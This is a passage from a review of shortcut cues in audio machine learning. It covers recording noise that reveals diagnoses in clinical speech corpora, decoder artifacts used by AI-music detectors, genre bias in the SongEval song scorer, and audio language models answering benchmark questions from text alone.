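| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

The researchers cleaned the recordings in two steps. They first used a noise reduction program that estimated the level of steady background noise in each frequency band and turned the band down whenever the sound fell below that level. They then normalised the levels by scaling every recording to the same maximum volume.

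Cleaning lowered the accuracy on Pitt silence to 63.1%. Since 168 of the 267 people had Alzheimer's, a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would also score about 63%, so the cleaned silence seems to have been nearly useless to the network. The 82% on full recordings is well above 63%, so the speech probably contains real signs of the disease. Cleaning barely affected the Mandarin scores, which suggests that it did not destroy much useful information.

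Liu and colleagues note that 82% is close to the scores on the challenge data. This is weak confirmation, because the challenge recordings are cleaned Pitt recordings, and that cleaning may also have been incomplete. The 61.3% score on ADReSSo silence is about ten points higher than always giving the more common answer would score, a larger gap than luck would normally produce with 235 recordings.

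The silence test, like the tempo-only test on ballroom music, cannot show whether a network trained on speech would use the cue. To find out, Liu and colleagues trained a network on only the subjects' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, giving each interviewer the label of the person they were interviewing. It got 83.1% of these labels right on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. The interviewers did not have the disease, so the network must have used something else that the recordings of the two speakers shared, most likely the background noise.

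Part of the 83.1% may have other explanations. For example, interviewers may speak more slowly to people with dementia. The researchers also do not say whether the test excluded the interviewers of people in the training data. If it did not, the network may have recognised individual sessions.

They also did not identify the cue or explain how it got into the corpus. They attribute it to background noise and other recording conditions, but they reduced the noise and normalised the level together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

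### Whether pauses could explain the result

Silence can be relevant to dementia. People with Alzheimer's have trouble finding words, and researchers often study their pauses as a sign of this, according to *Speech silence character as a diagnostic biomarker of early cognitive decline*. The review *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* found support for pauses as a marker in 15 studies. *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* removed the noise from its recordings, then found that 25 people with mild cognitive impairment paused for longer on average than 25 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education.

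Joining the silences removes most of this information. Suppose one person pauses 80 times for half a second and another pauses ten times for four seconds. Both produce 40 seconds of joined silence, and the network receives only the first 35 seconds. It can't determine where the pauses occurred or how long each one lasted.

Some information about pauses may survive. A join can leave a small click, so a clip with more pauses would have more clicks. Clip length could also be a cue, because Pitt recordings last 70 seconds on average and many probably have less than 35 seconds of silence. But noise reduction and level normalisation do not change clip length, and on cleaned silence the network was no more accurate than always giving the same answer. Any remaining information about pauses therefore cannot have contributed much to the original 98.9%.

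Pauses are also an unreliable sign across corpora. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Pitt with three Mandarin corpora in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*. The proportion of silence was higher among people with cognitive problems in three of the four corpora and lower in the fourth, which mixed several speaking tasks.

Lu and colleagues examined 70 speech and language measurements and found that 59 were higher among the patients in at least one corpus and lower in at least one other. They conclude that most clinical speech markers reverse direction under new conditions. However, a measurement unrelated to the disease would differ in the same direction in all four corpora only one time in eight, so about 61 of 70 such measurements would show conflicting directions by chance. The result is expected if most of the measurements have no stable relation to the disease,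 so it does not show that they reverse.

### Dysarthria in UA-Speech and TORGO

Two years before the Pitt study, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, found a similar problem with detecting dysarthria, which is unclear speech due to brain injury or neurological disease. UA-Speech has recordings of 15 people with cerebral palsy and 13 people without dysarthria, and TORGO has 15 speakers in all. Both were made to develop speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be an advantage. Other researchers then used them to test dysarthria detectors.

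Schu and colleagues first estimated how loud the speech was compared with the noise. In UA-Speech the average ratio was 3.7 decibels for healthy speakers and −7.6 for dysarthric speakers. In TORGO the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. Dysarthria itself could cause part of the difference, because someone with a weak voice will have a lower ratio than a healthy speaker recorded in the same room.

They then trained seven kinds of classifier, using either only the speech or only the non-speech segments. They tested each speaker with a classifier trained on all the others. The table shows five of the seven:

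| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with MFCCs | 81% | 100% | 60% | 89% |
| Convolutional network | 95% | 98% | 53% | 78% |
| Network with compressed spectrograms | 99% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95% | 98% | 60% | 58% |
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 55% | 58% | 56% | 58% |

Most classifiers did at least as well with only the non-speech segments as with speech. On TORGO, the support vector machine with MFCCs scored 89% on the non-speech segments alone but 58% when it also received the speech, so the speech seems to have interfered with classification.

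The comparison slightly favours non-speech, because the average UA-Speech speaker provided 22 minutes of non-speech and 9 minutes of speech. The researchers separated the two by using a speech recogniser to align each recording with its transcript, which may work less well for unclear speech. Fragments of dysarthric speech could therefore have ended up in the non-speech segments, but it would be surprising if these were easier to classify than the speech segments.

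Schu and colleagues suggest that frozen wav2vec 2.0 was less affected by the recording conditions because its training data included a lot of noisy speech. But it was not detecting dysarthria either, since its 55% on UA-Speech is about what it would score by calling all 28 speakers dysarthric.

### The same test on five corpora

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested how common the problem is in five corpora: TORGO, an extended version of the depression corpus DAIC-WOZ, two Parkinson's corpora called NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL, and UCLASS. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifiers there had to identify the place of recording instead of a disorder.

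The researchers used three sets of features: 88 standard voice measurements, a larger set of 6,373, and the output of wav2vec 2.0. For each set, they trained a classifier on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest. The input was the first second of each recording, the non-speech segments joined together, or the full recording, with or without noise reduction.

They report weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three feature sets.

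| Corpus | First second | Non-speech | Full | First second, denoised | Non-speech, denoised | Full, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Extended DAIC | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.61–0.69 |
| UCLASS (place) | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.75–0.85 |
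| MDVR-KCL | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.49–0.60 | 0.54–0.87 | 0.73–0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.68–0.74 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that non-speech audio often does as well as or better than full recordings across the datasets. Without noise reduction, this is true in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Three of these come from TORGO, three from UCLASS and two from the depression corpus, and none involve Parkinson's.

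The depression scores mean very little. Of the 275 people in that corpus, 209 are not depressed, or 76%. A program that always answers "not depressed" has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 is

2 × 0.76 × 1 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.864.

A classifier that labels everyone "not depressed" has an F1 of 0 for "depressed" and 0.864 for "not depressed". With 76% of people not depressed, its weighted average is 0.76 × 0.864, or 0.66, the same as several scores in the table. The highest score, 0.75, could still be luck in a test of about 55 people. Full recordings and their first seconds also received identical scores with each of the three feature sets, so either the classifier learned almost nothing from the audio or the two conditions accidentally used the same features.

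UCLASS shows that non-speech can reveal the recording site, but the classifier was given that task, so it was not a horse. The corpus is more useful as a test of noise reduction. Denoising lowered the scores on non-speech to 0.61–0.66, but scores on full recordings stayed at 0.75–0.85. Noise reduction may therefore leave traces of the room in the speech, where a test on silence would miss them. Alternatively, the speakers at each site may have sounded different, since the corpus includes both children and adults.

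So TORGO is the only one of the five where non-speech audio clearly competes with speech at detecting a disorder. A fifth of its speakers is only three people, so Jouaiti and Ma's result would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the larger test by Schu and colleagues.

#### The Parkinson's corpora

For MDVR-KCL, non-speech scores of 0.46 to 0.59 are far below those for full recordings. The one exception is denoised non-speech, which scored 0.87 with the largest feature set but 0.60 and 0.54 with the other two. The corpus has 37 speakers, so only about seven were in the test, and one person could change the accuracy by 14 percentage points.

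The results on NeuroVoz are harder to interpret. Its creators report recording all 112 participants with the same equipment in the same environment, but classifiers scored almost as well on non-speech audio as on full recordings. Noise reduction lowered the non-speech scores to between 0.48 and 0.62 and hardly affected the scores for full recordings. The speech therefore probably contains enough evidence on its own, even if the background differs slightly between the groups.

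Breath and faint speech may also have survived in the non-speech segments. Jouaiti and Ma used a strict setting that counted sound as speech only when the detection program rated it fairly likely to be speech, so weak or unclear speech could easily have been labelled non-speech. Noise reduction would remove some of the breath and faint speech along with the background, so the drop in the NeuroVoz scores does not show which of these mattered.

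The first second is a poor test for this corpus because 90% of the recordings contain speech in that second. In TORGO and the depression corpus, about 85% of recordings have no speech in the first second, though the interviewer is sometimes audible in the depression corpus.

#### Loudness

Jouaiti and Ma also looked for the cue in TORGO. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a classifier's answers among its measurements, and found that loudness measurements mattered most. Loudness depends on the distance to the microphone and the recording level, but dysarthria can also weaken the voice. Loudness could therefore be a confound, a symptom or both.

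They then adjusted all the recordings to the same average level. F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.83 for full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 for non-speech. The classifier for full recordings now relied mainly on how much the sound of the vowels and the shape of the spectrum varied. Loudness was an important cue but not a necessary one, so normalising it did not fix the problem with the corpus. In Pitt, normalisation together with noise reduction apparently removed most of the cue.

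### Depression and the interviewer's questions

Even in a perfectly recorded interview, the interviewer's words can reveal the diagnosis. In DAIC-WOZ, an animated character called Ellie interviews people about their lives. A person in another room controls Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on transcripts of either the participant's answers or Ellie's prompts. Because the models were trained on text, they could not directly use background noise or tone of voice.

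The researchers trained on 107 interviews and evaluated on 35, 12 of them with depressed people. A language model scored an F1 of 0.72 from the answers and 0.84 from Ellie's prompts. A second model, which ignores word order, scored 0.85 from the answers and 0.88 from the prompts. These scores correspond to nine mistakes from the answers and five from the prompts for the language model, and five and four for the second model, so the advantage of the prompts is uncertain. Still, Ellie's prompts alone were enough to classify about 30 of the 35 people correctly.

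Burdisso and colleagues then looked at which words the second model associated with depression. In the participants' answers, these words were spread across the whole interview, but in Ellie's prompts, most came from a short passage after the halfway point, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. If someone says they have had a diagnosis, Ellie follows up with questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". The model could use these questions without seeing the answers. The language model did just as well with only the second half of Ellie's prompts, but its F1 fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

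Past therapy is relevant to depression, much as symptoms are relevant to COVID-19, but the model could use this information only because a person had already asked about it and reacted to the answer. A clinic that wants to know about past therapy can ask patients directly, and researchers who want to know whether depression affects language should leave out the interviewer's prompts.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the DAIC-WOZ scores were too high for both the prompts and the answers. The researchers chose the version of each model that did best on the original 35 interviews and tested it on 47 new ones. The score of the model that ignores word order fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with the prompts and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the answers. Their language model scored 0.68 with the answers and 0.53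 with the prompts.

In ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus with human interviewers, the language model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. Watawana and colleagues attribute this to questions about family, work and the previous week. They had no official transcripts, so they ran speech recognition on the gaps between the participant's utterances. In another corpus, this method produced the interviewer turn "Thanks for watching!", probably a false transcription of background sound. Some recording noise may therefore have affected the text given to the language model.

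### Repairing the training data

Researchers can put the same noise in both groups' recordings instead of trying to remove it. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) add background noise from the pauses in a patient's recording to a healthy person's recording, and vice versa, so that both recordings contain both noises.

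The noises also have to be equally loud relative to the speech. If P_h is the power of the healthy person's speech and P_p the power of the patient's, the patient's noise has to be multiplied by

√(P_h / P_p)

before it goes into the healthy recording. If the healthy voice has four times the power, the patient's noise goes in at twice its original amplitude. The healthy person's noise goes into the patient's recording at half its amplitude.

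Amiri and Kodrasi tested this on clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's and 50 healthy people. They introduced a confound by adding, for example, kitchen noise to one group's recordings and living-room noise to the other's, with the speech 20 decibels louder than the noise. A convolutional network trained on these recordings scored 99.9% on test recordings with the same added noise but 54.1% on clean ones.

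With the exact noise mixed into both groups during training, the network scored 70.5% on noisy recordings and 68.3% on clean ones. The similar scores suggest that it no longer relied on the noise. In practice, researchers have to estimate the noise from the pauses, which gave scores of 76.3% and 67.4%. The larger gap shows that the repair was incomplete, but it recovered most of the network's useful ability.

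Frozen wav2vec 2.0 also used the planted noise, scoring 98.1% on noisy recordings and 70.3% on clean ones. Freezing a pretrained network therefore does not reliably protect against this kind of confound.

#### Noise reduction can leave a cue

Noise reduction also changes the speech, in ways that may depend on the original noise. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, tested this on recordings of four emotions, with a different noise added to each emotion. A classifier trained and tested on clean speech scored 59.3%. Classifiers trained and tested on the noisy recordings after noise reduction scored about 75% with one advanced program and about 76% with another. Cleaned speech should not be easier to classify than originally clean speech, so the programs must have left or created a cue to the class.

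Mixing all four noises into every recording worked better. With noise estimated from the pauses, the classifier scored 48.0% on noisy recordings and 47.8% on clean ones. It no longer relied on the planted noise, but the extra noise lowered its score by about 11 points compared with training on clean speech. When the noise was louder, this version's scores on noisy and clean recordings differed by about 12 points.

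#### Testing on another corpus

Results on independent recordings complicate the conclusion about Pitt. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original Pitt recordings and on several cleaned versions, then tested them on the Lu corpus, 56 English recordings of different people doing the same task. The model trained on the original recordings did best, with an F1 of 0.74, averaged equally over the two classes. Applying the same noise reduction to the training and test recordings did not improve on that score.

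A model that relied entirely on Pitt's background noise should have done little better than chance on Lu, unless the groups there differ in a similar way. Testing on Lu's silent segments would settle whether they do. Sun and colleagues found that their main model did about equally well within Pitt with or without denoising, unlike Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned network, so their model may have made little use of the noise. But with only 56 recordings, the 0.74 has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

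Lu, Liu and colleagues got a much worse result in the other direction, when they trained classifiers on wav2vec 2.0 features from the three Mandarin corpora and tested them on Pitt. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.57, depending on the layer. A classifier that used transcripts instead of audio reached 0.74. The change of language may explain some of the audio classifiers' failure, so their low AUC does not show that they had relied on recording conditions.

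Zhong, Janse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Non-Diagnostic Speech Data for Developing Parkinson's Disease Classifiers*, ran a similar test between two carefully recorded corpora. They trained a model on PC-GITA, a Spanish corpus recorded in a soundproof booth, and tested it on Dutch speech. It labelled 99% of the patients as having Parkinson's, but also 93% of the healthy people. The AUC was 0.74, so the model ranked patients above healthy people fairly well and mainly had the wrong threshold. The Dutch speakers also gave much shorter answers than the Spanish speakers, and the Dutch patients had been ill for less time, so the failure need not involve a confound.

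### How to record a clinical corpus

Recording both groups in the same way is better than any of these repairs. *HUPA*, a Spanish corpus of healthy and disordered voices, is a good model. Its creators recorded everyone in the same room, with the microphone about 15 centimetres from the mouth, the recording level fixed, and automatic volume adjustment and noise reduction turned off. With a fixed level and distance, a quiet voice stays quiet in the recording, so researchers do not have to normalise away a possible symptom.

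*X-Vectors*, a Parkinson's study, recorded its main participants in hospital consultation rooms and additional healthy people at home or at work. It used the same devices and chose quiet rooms, but a classifier could still learn the difference between a hospital and a home.

Collecting data at several clinics can help because no single room dominates. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) contains recordings made under uniform conditions at nine German memory clinics. Each clinic needs to record patients and healthy people in similar proportions, or the clinic becomes a cue, as the country did in the tuberculosis data. The time of recording can also become a cue. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* describes a depression study in which researchers plan to keep the microphone and its position constant and note the time of each recording, so they can check whether the time affects the results.

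Existing benchmarks will probably remain in use because clinical recordings are expensive and hard to share. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found a median accuracy of 95% across voice studies, but rated 43 of the 44 studies at high risk of bias. Seventeen of the studies used the same small family of public datasets. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained networks on 12 clinical and emotional speech datasets and found none that worked reliably on all of them.

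Jouaiti and Ma recommend that researchers report the recording device and location and routinely test their models on non-speech segments. The test needs only a speech detection program and the recordings researchers already have. It is most informative when its score is compared with that of a model that always gives the same answer. That comparison would have shown that an F1 of 0.66 on the depression corpus is no evidence of a cue.

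## Detectors of AI-generated music and automatic song scoring

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a short text prompt into a finished song, and people upload many of these songs to streaming platforms. *Beyond Artifacts* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a listening test in which 97% of participants could not tell fully synthetic music from human-composed tracks. Software has distinguished the two with over 99% accuracy in several tests, at least partly by using faint, regular peaks in the spectrum. These peaks have nothing to do with the music, but unlike the background noise in clinical recordings, they come from the process that the software is supposed to detect.

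### Why generated music has extra peaks

Many music generators first produce a compact sequence of numbers that represents the song, then use a decoder to turn that sequence into a waveform. A waveform needs tens of thousands of values per second, so the decoder lengthens the sequence in several steps. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, worked out what these steps do to the sound.

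A common kind of step inserts zeros between the existing values and then smooths the result with a short learned filter. Suppose a sequence has 100 values per second, all equal to 1, and the decoder makes it four times as long:

1, 1, 1, … → 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …

The steady sequence is now a pulse that repeats 100 times a second, so it has energy at 100 Hz and 200 Hz. Real sequences vary, but their average is usually not zero, and that constant part adds the same peaks to the music. A filter that repeated each value four times would remove the peaks completely. Training is unlikely to produce exactly that filter, so some of each peak tends to remain.

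Each later step copies the peaks from earlier ones. The decoder of Encodec, a neural network that compresses audio, lengthens its sequence by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a total factor of 320. At 48,000 samples per second, this allows 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz from zero to the highest frequency.

In theory, the positions of the peaks depend only on the decoder's design. To check this, the researchers trained another audio compressor, DAC, four times: once on each of two music collections, and twice on a third from different random starting points. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, with slightly different heights.

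Their detector averages the spectrum over a whole track, which blurs the notes into a smooth curve but leaves the fixed peaks. It then subtracts the curve and computes a weighted sum of what remains. After training on songs from one version of Suno and one of Udio, it correctly classified every test song from those versions and 99.97% of the human tracks. It also detected at least 99.9% of songs from two other versions of Suno, but only 40% from another version of Udio, perhaps because that version has a different decoder.

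The human tracks in this test came from the Free Music Archive (FMA) and the generated ones from the SONICS dataset, so any difference between the two collections could have raised the score. The detector's failure on Udio songs is evidence against this explanation, because those songs also came from SONICS and a detector that was mainly telling the collections apart should have caught them.

The peaks may not fully explain why the detector works, though. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* shows clear patterns for Encodec, DAC and Suno but fuzzier ones for other generators, whose output the detector still recognised well. A reviewer of the paper also asked why the detector worked when the peaks did not appear.

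### Human music as the fake class

Collections of human and AI-generated music can differ in genre or file format. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) avoided this problem by making their fakes from the human tracks. They passed 25,000 FMA tracks through nine versions of four decoding systems and saved the results at the original bitrate. Each fake had the same melody, performers and genre as its original.

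A simple neural network classified these recordings with 99.8% accuracy. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, which composes new music from text and uses Encodec's decoder.

The network did much worse after some ordinary edits and after re-encoding in common file formats. It missed most of the altered fakes, and nearly all for some decoders, but still classified the altered human tracks correctly. A network trained on one decoder usually detected fakes from that decoder at other quality settings, but missed almost all fakes from a different decoder family.

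Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the network relied on traces of particular decoders and labelled music "real" whenever it detected none. More training on edited recordings or a new decoder restored its accuracy, but Afchar and colleagues warn that there will always be another edit or generator missing from the training data.

Commercial detectors can have similar weaknesses. In *The AI Music Arms Race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,000 tracks from an older music dataset and 20,000 released by users of Suno and Udio. They found that changing the sampling rate was enough to make a commercial detector misclassify tracks.

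### A detector that tolerates changes of speed

Playing a song faster raises all its frequencies by the same factor, so the peaks are no longer at the frequencies a detector checks. If a song plays 10% faster, peaks at 1,000 and 2,000 Hz move to 1,100 and 2,200 Hz. On a logarithmic frequency scale, however, both peaks move by the same distance, so the pattern keeps its shape.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, used this property. Their detector learns one pattern of peaks, slides it along the logarithmic spectrum and scores the best match. They compared it with their own version of the earlier peak detector on 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 FMA tracks. These are the F1 scores:

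| Training recordings | Test recordings | Earlier detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Unaltered | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

The new detector's AUC in the second row was 0.986, so it ranked most generated songs above human ones, but many generated songs scored below the fixed threshold. The new detector's advantage was much smaller on Udio. When both detectors were trained and tested on speed-changed recordings, the new one had an F1 of 0.855 and the earlier one 0.842.

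The position of the best match also gives an estimate of how much someone changed the speed. For Suno v5, the estimated factor was off by only 0.0004 on average. Such precision would be very hard to get from genre or general sound quality, so it is good evidence that the detector was locating a sharp pattern at known frequencies.

Dugelay and colleagues did not test equalisation or file compression, and the detector needs retraining for each new generator.

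### Generation or processing

The tests with altered AI-generated songs mostly measured how many of them a detector misses. Labelling a musician's own work as AI may do more harm, and ordinary audio processing can cause that error too.

*ArtifactNet* (Oh, 2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of neural audio compression in what remains after software separates a song into its parts. An early version labelled 98.7% of human-made tracks in MP3 format as AI-generated, apparently because MP3 compression also discards part of the sound and the network did not distinguish the two kinds of loss.

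Oh then retrained the network with every track in four formats. The error rate fell to 8.0% on the hardest collection of MP3s, although that collection seems to have been part of the training data. The error rate was 5.4% on a separate test of difficult human tracks from FMA and YouTube.

Oh also ran two published detectors on human music from several sources. SpecTTTra labelled 19% of it as AI-generated, and CLAM labelled 69%. CLAM's result is suspiciously bad, since it mislabelled 67% of the human tracks from the collection its developers used for training. A difference in how Oh prepared the audio may partly explain this.

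Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, used only edited human music as the negative class. Hard negatives are examples that a classifier can easily mistake for its target. The researchers searched YouTube for versions of 95 songs and collected 311 AI versions and 311 edited ones, such as remixes and slowed or re-encoded copies. They kept all versions of a song in the same data split and trained a network on ten-second clips.

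The balanced accuracy was 81% for whole videos. On single clips, the F1 was 0.836 for AI music and 0.720 for edited music. Because 63% of the test clips were AI, labelling every clip as AI would have given an F1 of 0.77 for AI music, so 0.836 is less impressive than it looks. The network mistook 28% of the edited clips for AI.

The network could often distinguish generation from editing, but much less reliably than the 99% scores for unedited music would suggest. The study can't show how much of the difference is due to editing, because it did not test the same network on AI versions against the original songs and had only about 420 training videos. It also did not test any existing detectors, so it is unknown whether they would mistake these remixes for AI.

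The 81% may be partly inflated. Moroşanu and colleagues split the data by song but do not mention splitting it by YouTube channel. If one channel posted AI versions of several songs, the network could have learned to recognize that channel's production style, much as genre classifiers learned to recognize artists. The researchers also could not always tell whether the "edited" uploads involved AI tools, so some of them may have.

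A larger benchmark, *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of these problems. Its 361,166 tracks include music from ten generators, matched in style to human compositions to make genre and tempo less useful as shortcuts. It also includes 8,672 human tracks from before 2010 to measure false alarms on an unfamiliar collection. But it applies compression, effects and noise only to the generated tracks, so those tests can show whether processing hides that a track was generated, but not whether processed human music sets off a false alarm.

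### Whether a detector of decoder traces is a horse

A detector that relies on spectral peaks could label a song correctly without any information about its melody, rhythm or words. This arguably does not make it a horse, because its task is to identify generated audio and generation causes the peaks. Similarly, someone can expose a forged painting by its modern pigment without judging the brushwork. The peaks would also pass the causal test for spoofing detectors, under which traces of synthesis itself count as legitimate evidence. If most listeners cannot tell generated songs from human-made ones, an inaudible cue may be the best one available.

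The other answer starts from the experiment that reached 99.8%, in which all the fakes were human performances that had passed through a decoder. The network was scored correct for labelling them as fake, although people had written and played every note. It would presumably also label a musician's recording as fake if the musician had stored it with a neural audio compressor. If a band recorded its own performance of a song that Suno had written, the recording would contain no decoder traces.

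Whether a peak detector is a horse depends on its stated task, as it did with tempo in ballroom music. It is not a horse if its task is to determine whether a known decoder produced the audio, but it is one if it is supposed to determine whether a person composed or performed the music. Cros Vila and colleagues argue that researchers need to think carefully about the definition of "AI music", and this dependence on the task is a practical reason to do so. Under either definition, a detector that labels human music as AI because of MP3 compression is using an irrelevant cue.

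Some researchers use a song's lyrics instead. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) transcribes a song with speech recognition, then applies methods for detecting AI-written text. It reports that this approach handles altered recordings and different generators better than audio detectors do. However, it tests whether the lyrics are AI-written, which doesn't establish whether the music is AI-generated, since people can sing AI-written lyrics and generators can sing lyrics written by people.

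Han and colleagues built a detector that combines features meant to represent vocals, audio effects and musical structure. On songs from recent generators, its F1 was 18.5 points higher than the best earlier detector's. This improvement does not prove that the system uses musical properties. The features come from pretrained networks that receive the audio, so they may also contain traces of the decoder, just as WavLM's features encode the length of a silence.

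### Automatic song scores that favour pop

Developers of music generators also use software to judge how good a song is. They use the scores to select training data, compare generators and reward a generator for better output. SongEval, a widely used scoring model, was trained on people's ratings of generated songs. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SongEval relies on genre.

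Genre and rating are correlated in the training data. Pop accounts for 1,131 of about 2,400 songs and has an average score of 3.50, while the 67 jazz songs average 2.44. The songs are synthetic, so jazz may have scored lower because the generators were worse at it, not because the raters were unfair to it.

SongEval gives real music similar scores. The researchers tested it on 1,500 recordings from two collections, with equal numbers from ten genres in each. In one collection, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, and the other had similar gaps. If the low ratings were due to the generators' poor jazz, SongEval is applying them to human jazz musicians too. However, the recordings from different genres may not be equally good, so this test alone cannot show that the scores are wrong.

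The researchers also trained a separate classifier to recognise pop and used its output to measure how much each recording resembled pop. The rank correlation between this measure and SongEval's scores was 0.81 in one collection and 0.88 in the other, where 1 would mean that both put the recordings in the same order.

Comparisons with human preferences are more direct evidence of bias. SongEval agreed with people about which of two pieces was better 68.7% of the time. The table shows how often people and the model preferred the first genre in a pair, before and after the researchers corrected the model:

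| Pair | People | SongEval | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop or jazz | 46% | 62% | 46% |
| Pop or classical | 68% | 81% | 84% |
| Pop or rock | 65% | 77% | 81% |
| Pop or hip hop | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| Jazz or classical | 60% | 44% | 44% |

The original model favoured pop too often in three of the four pop comparisons and undervalued jazz against classical. The bias towards pop over jazz was far larger in a second set of comparisons, but that set is weaker evidence because its preferences were pseudo-labels rather than direct human judgements.

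Genre can be a useful cue, because people also preferred pop in some of these pairs. SongEval was more accurate when the two pieces came from different genres (71.3%) than when they came from the same one (66.9%). It may have got some of the mixed pairs right through genre alone, which it can't do when both pieces are jazz.

### Correcting the scores

Zhang and colleagues retrained SongEval with two changes. The first cubes each song's squared error, which gives large errors much more weight. The second adds a penalty when the average error for one genre differs from the overall average, to keep the model from improving mainly on pop.

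Agreement with people rose from 68.7% to 71.5% overall, from 66.9% to 70.3% within genres, and from 71.3% to 73.5% between genres. The correlation with resemblance to pop fell from 0.88 to 0.68 in one collection and from 0.81 to 0.62 in the other.

After the correction, the model favored pop over jazz exactly as often as people did, but it still favored pop over rock and classical music too often, and slightly more than before. One likely reason is that both changes still treat the original ratings as correct. A model that reproduced every rating perfectly would have no error in any genre and incur no penalty, yet it would still give jazz an average of 2.44 and pop 3.50. Removing that difference would require new ratings, ideally of recordings that are equally good examples of their genres.

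## Audio language models that answer without the audio

Most of the models in the earlier cases receive only sound, so any irrelevant cue has to be in the recording. An audio language model also receives text, such as a written question about the recording. Developers usually build one by connecting a text model to an audio encoder, a network that turns sound into numbers the text model can process, and then training the combination. On three common tests, eight of these models kept an average of 60% to 72% of their score when given the questions without the recordings.

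The tests are mostly multiple-choice. MMAU, one of the best known, has 10,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, and researchers often use a subset of 1,000. Each item has a recording, a question and usually four options, one of which is correct.

### How a question gives away its answer

One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound". Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* that a model can answer this from the word "moo" alone.

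Other clues are less obvious. In *Are you really listening?* (2025), Zang, O'Brien and colleagues gave text-only models the questions from MuChoMusic, a music benchmark. One question is which instrument starts a piece, and the options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the tune because it is not an instrument, then correctly guessed the guitar because many songs start with one. The best text-only model answered 56.4% of the questions correctly.

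Even the length of an option can be a cue. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) reports that the longest option was correct 45% of the time in the data it examined. A program that always chose the longest option would far outscore random guessing, much as a program using only tempo did with ballroom dances. The four audio models tested chose the longest option 43% to 52% of the time.

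López and colleagues also had language models reword the options, usually making them longer, without changing the recordings. Rewording only the wrong options lowered the accuracy of one model, Audio Flamingo 2, from 63% to as low as 27% on MMAU, while rewording only the correct option raised it to as much as 78%.

### Text prior and the right baseline

Foo and colleagues use "text prior" to mean how much of a benchmark a model can answer from the text and general knowledge. They tested each audio model with and without the recordings, and also tested the text model it was built from. These are the average accuracies:

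| Benchmark | Chance | Original text model | Audio model, no recording | Audio model, with recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0% | 37.4% | 44.6% | 68.6% |
| MMAR | 25.0% | 30.4% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% |

The text-prior rate is the accuracy without the recording divided by the accuracy with it. On MMAU, the rate is 44.6 / 68.6, or 65%. The audio models usually did better without recordings than the original text models, so training on audio questions may also have taught them to use clues in the text.

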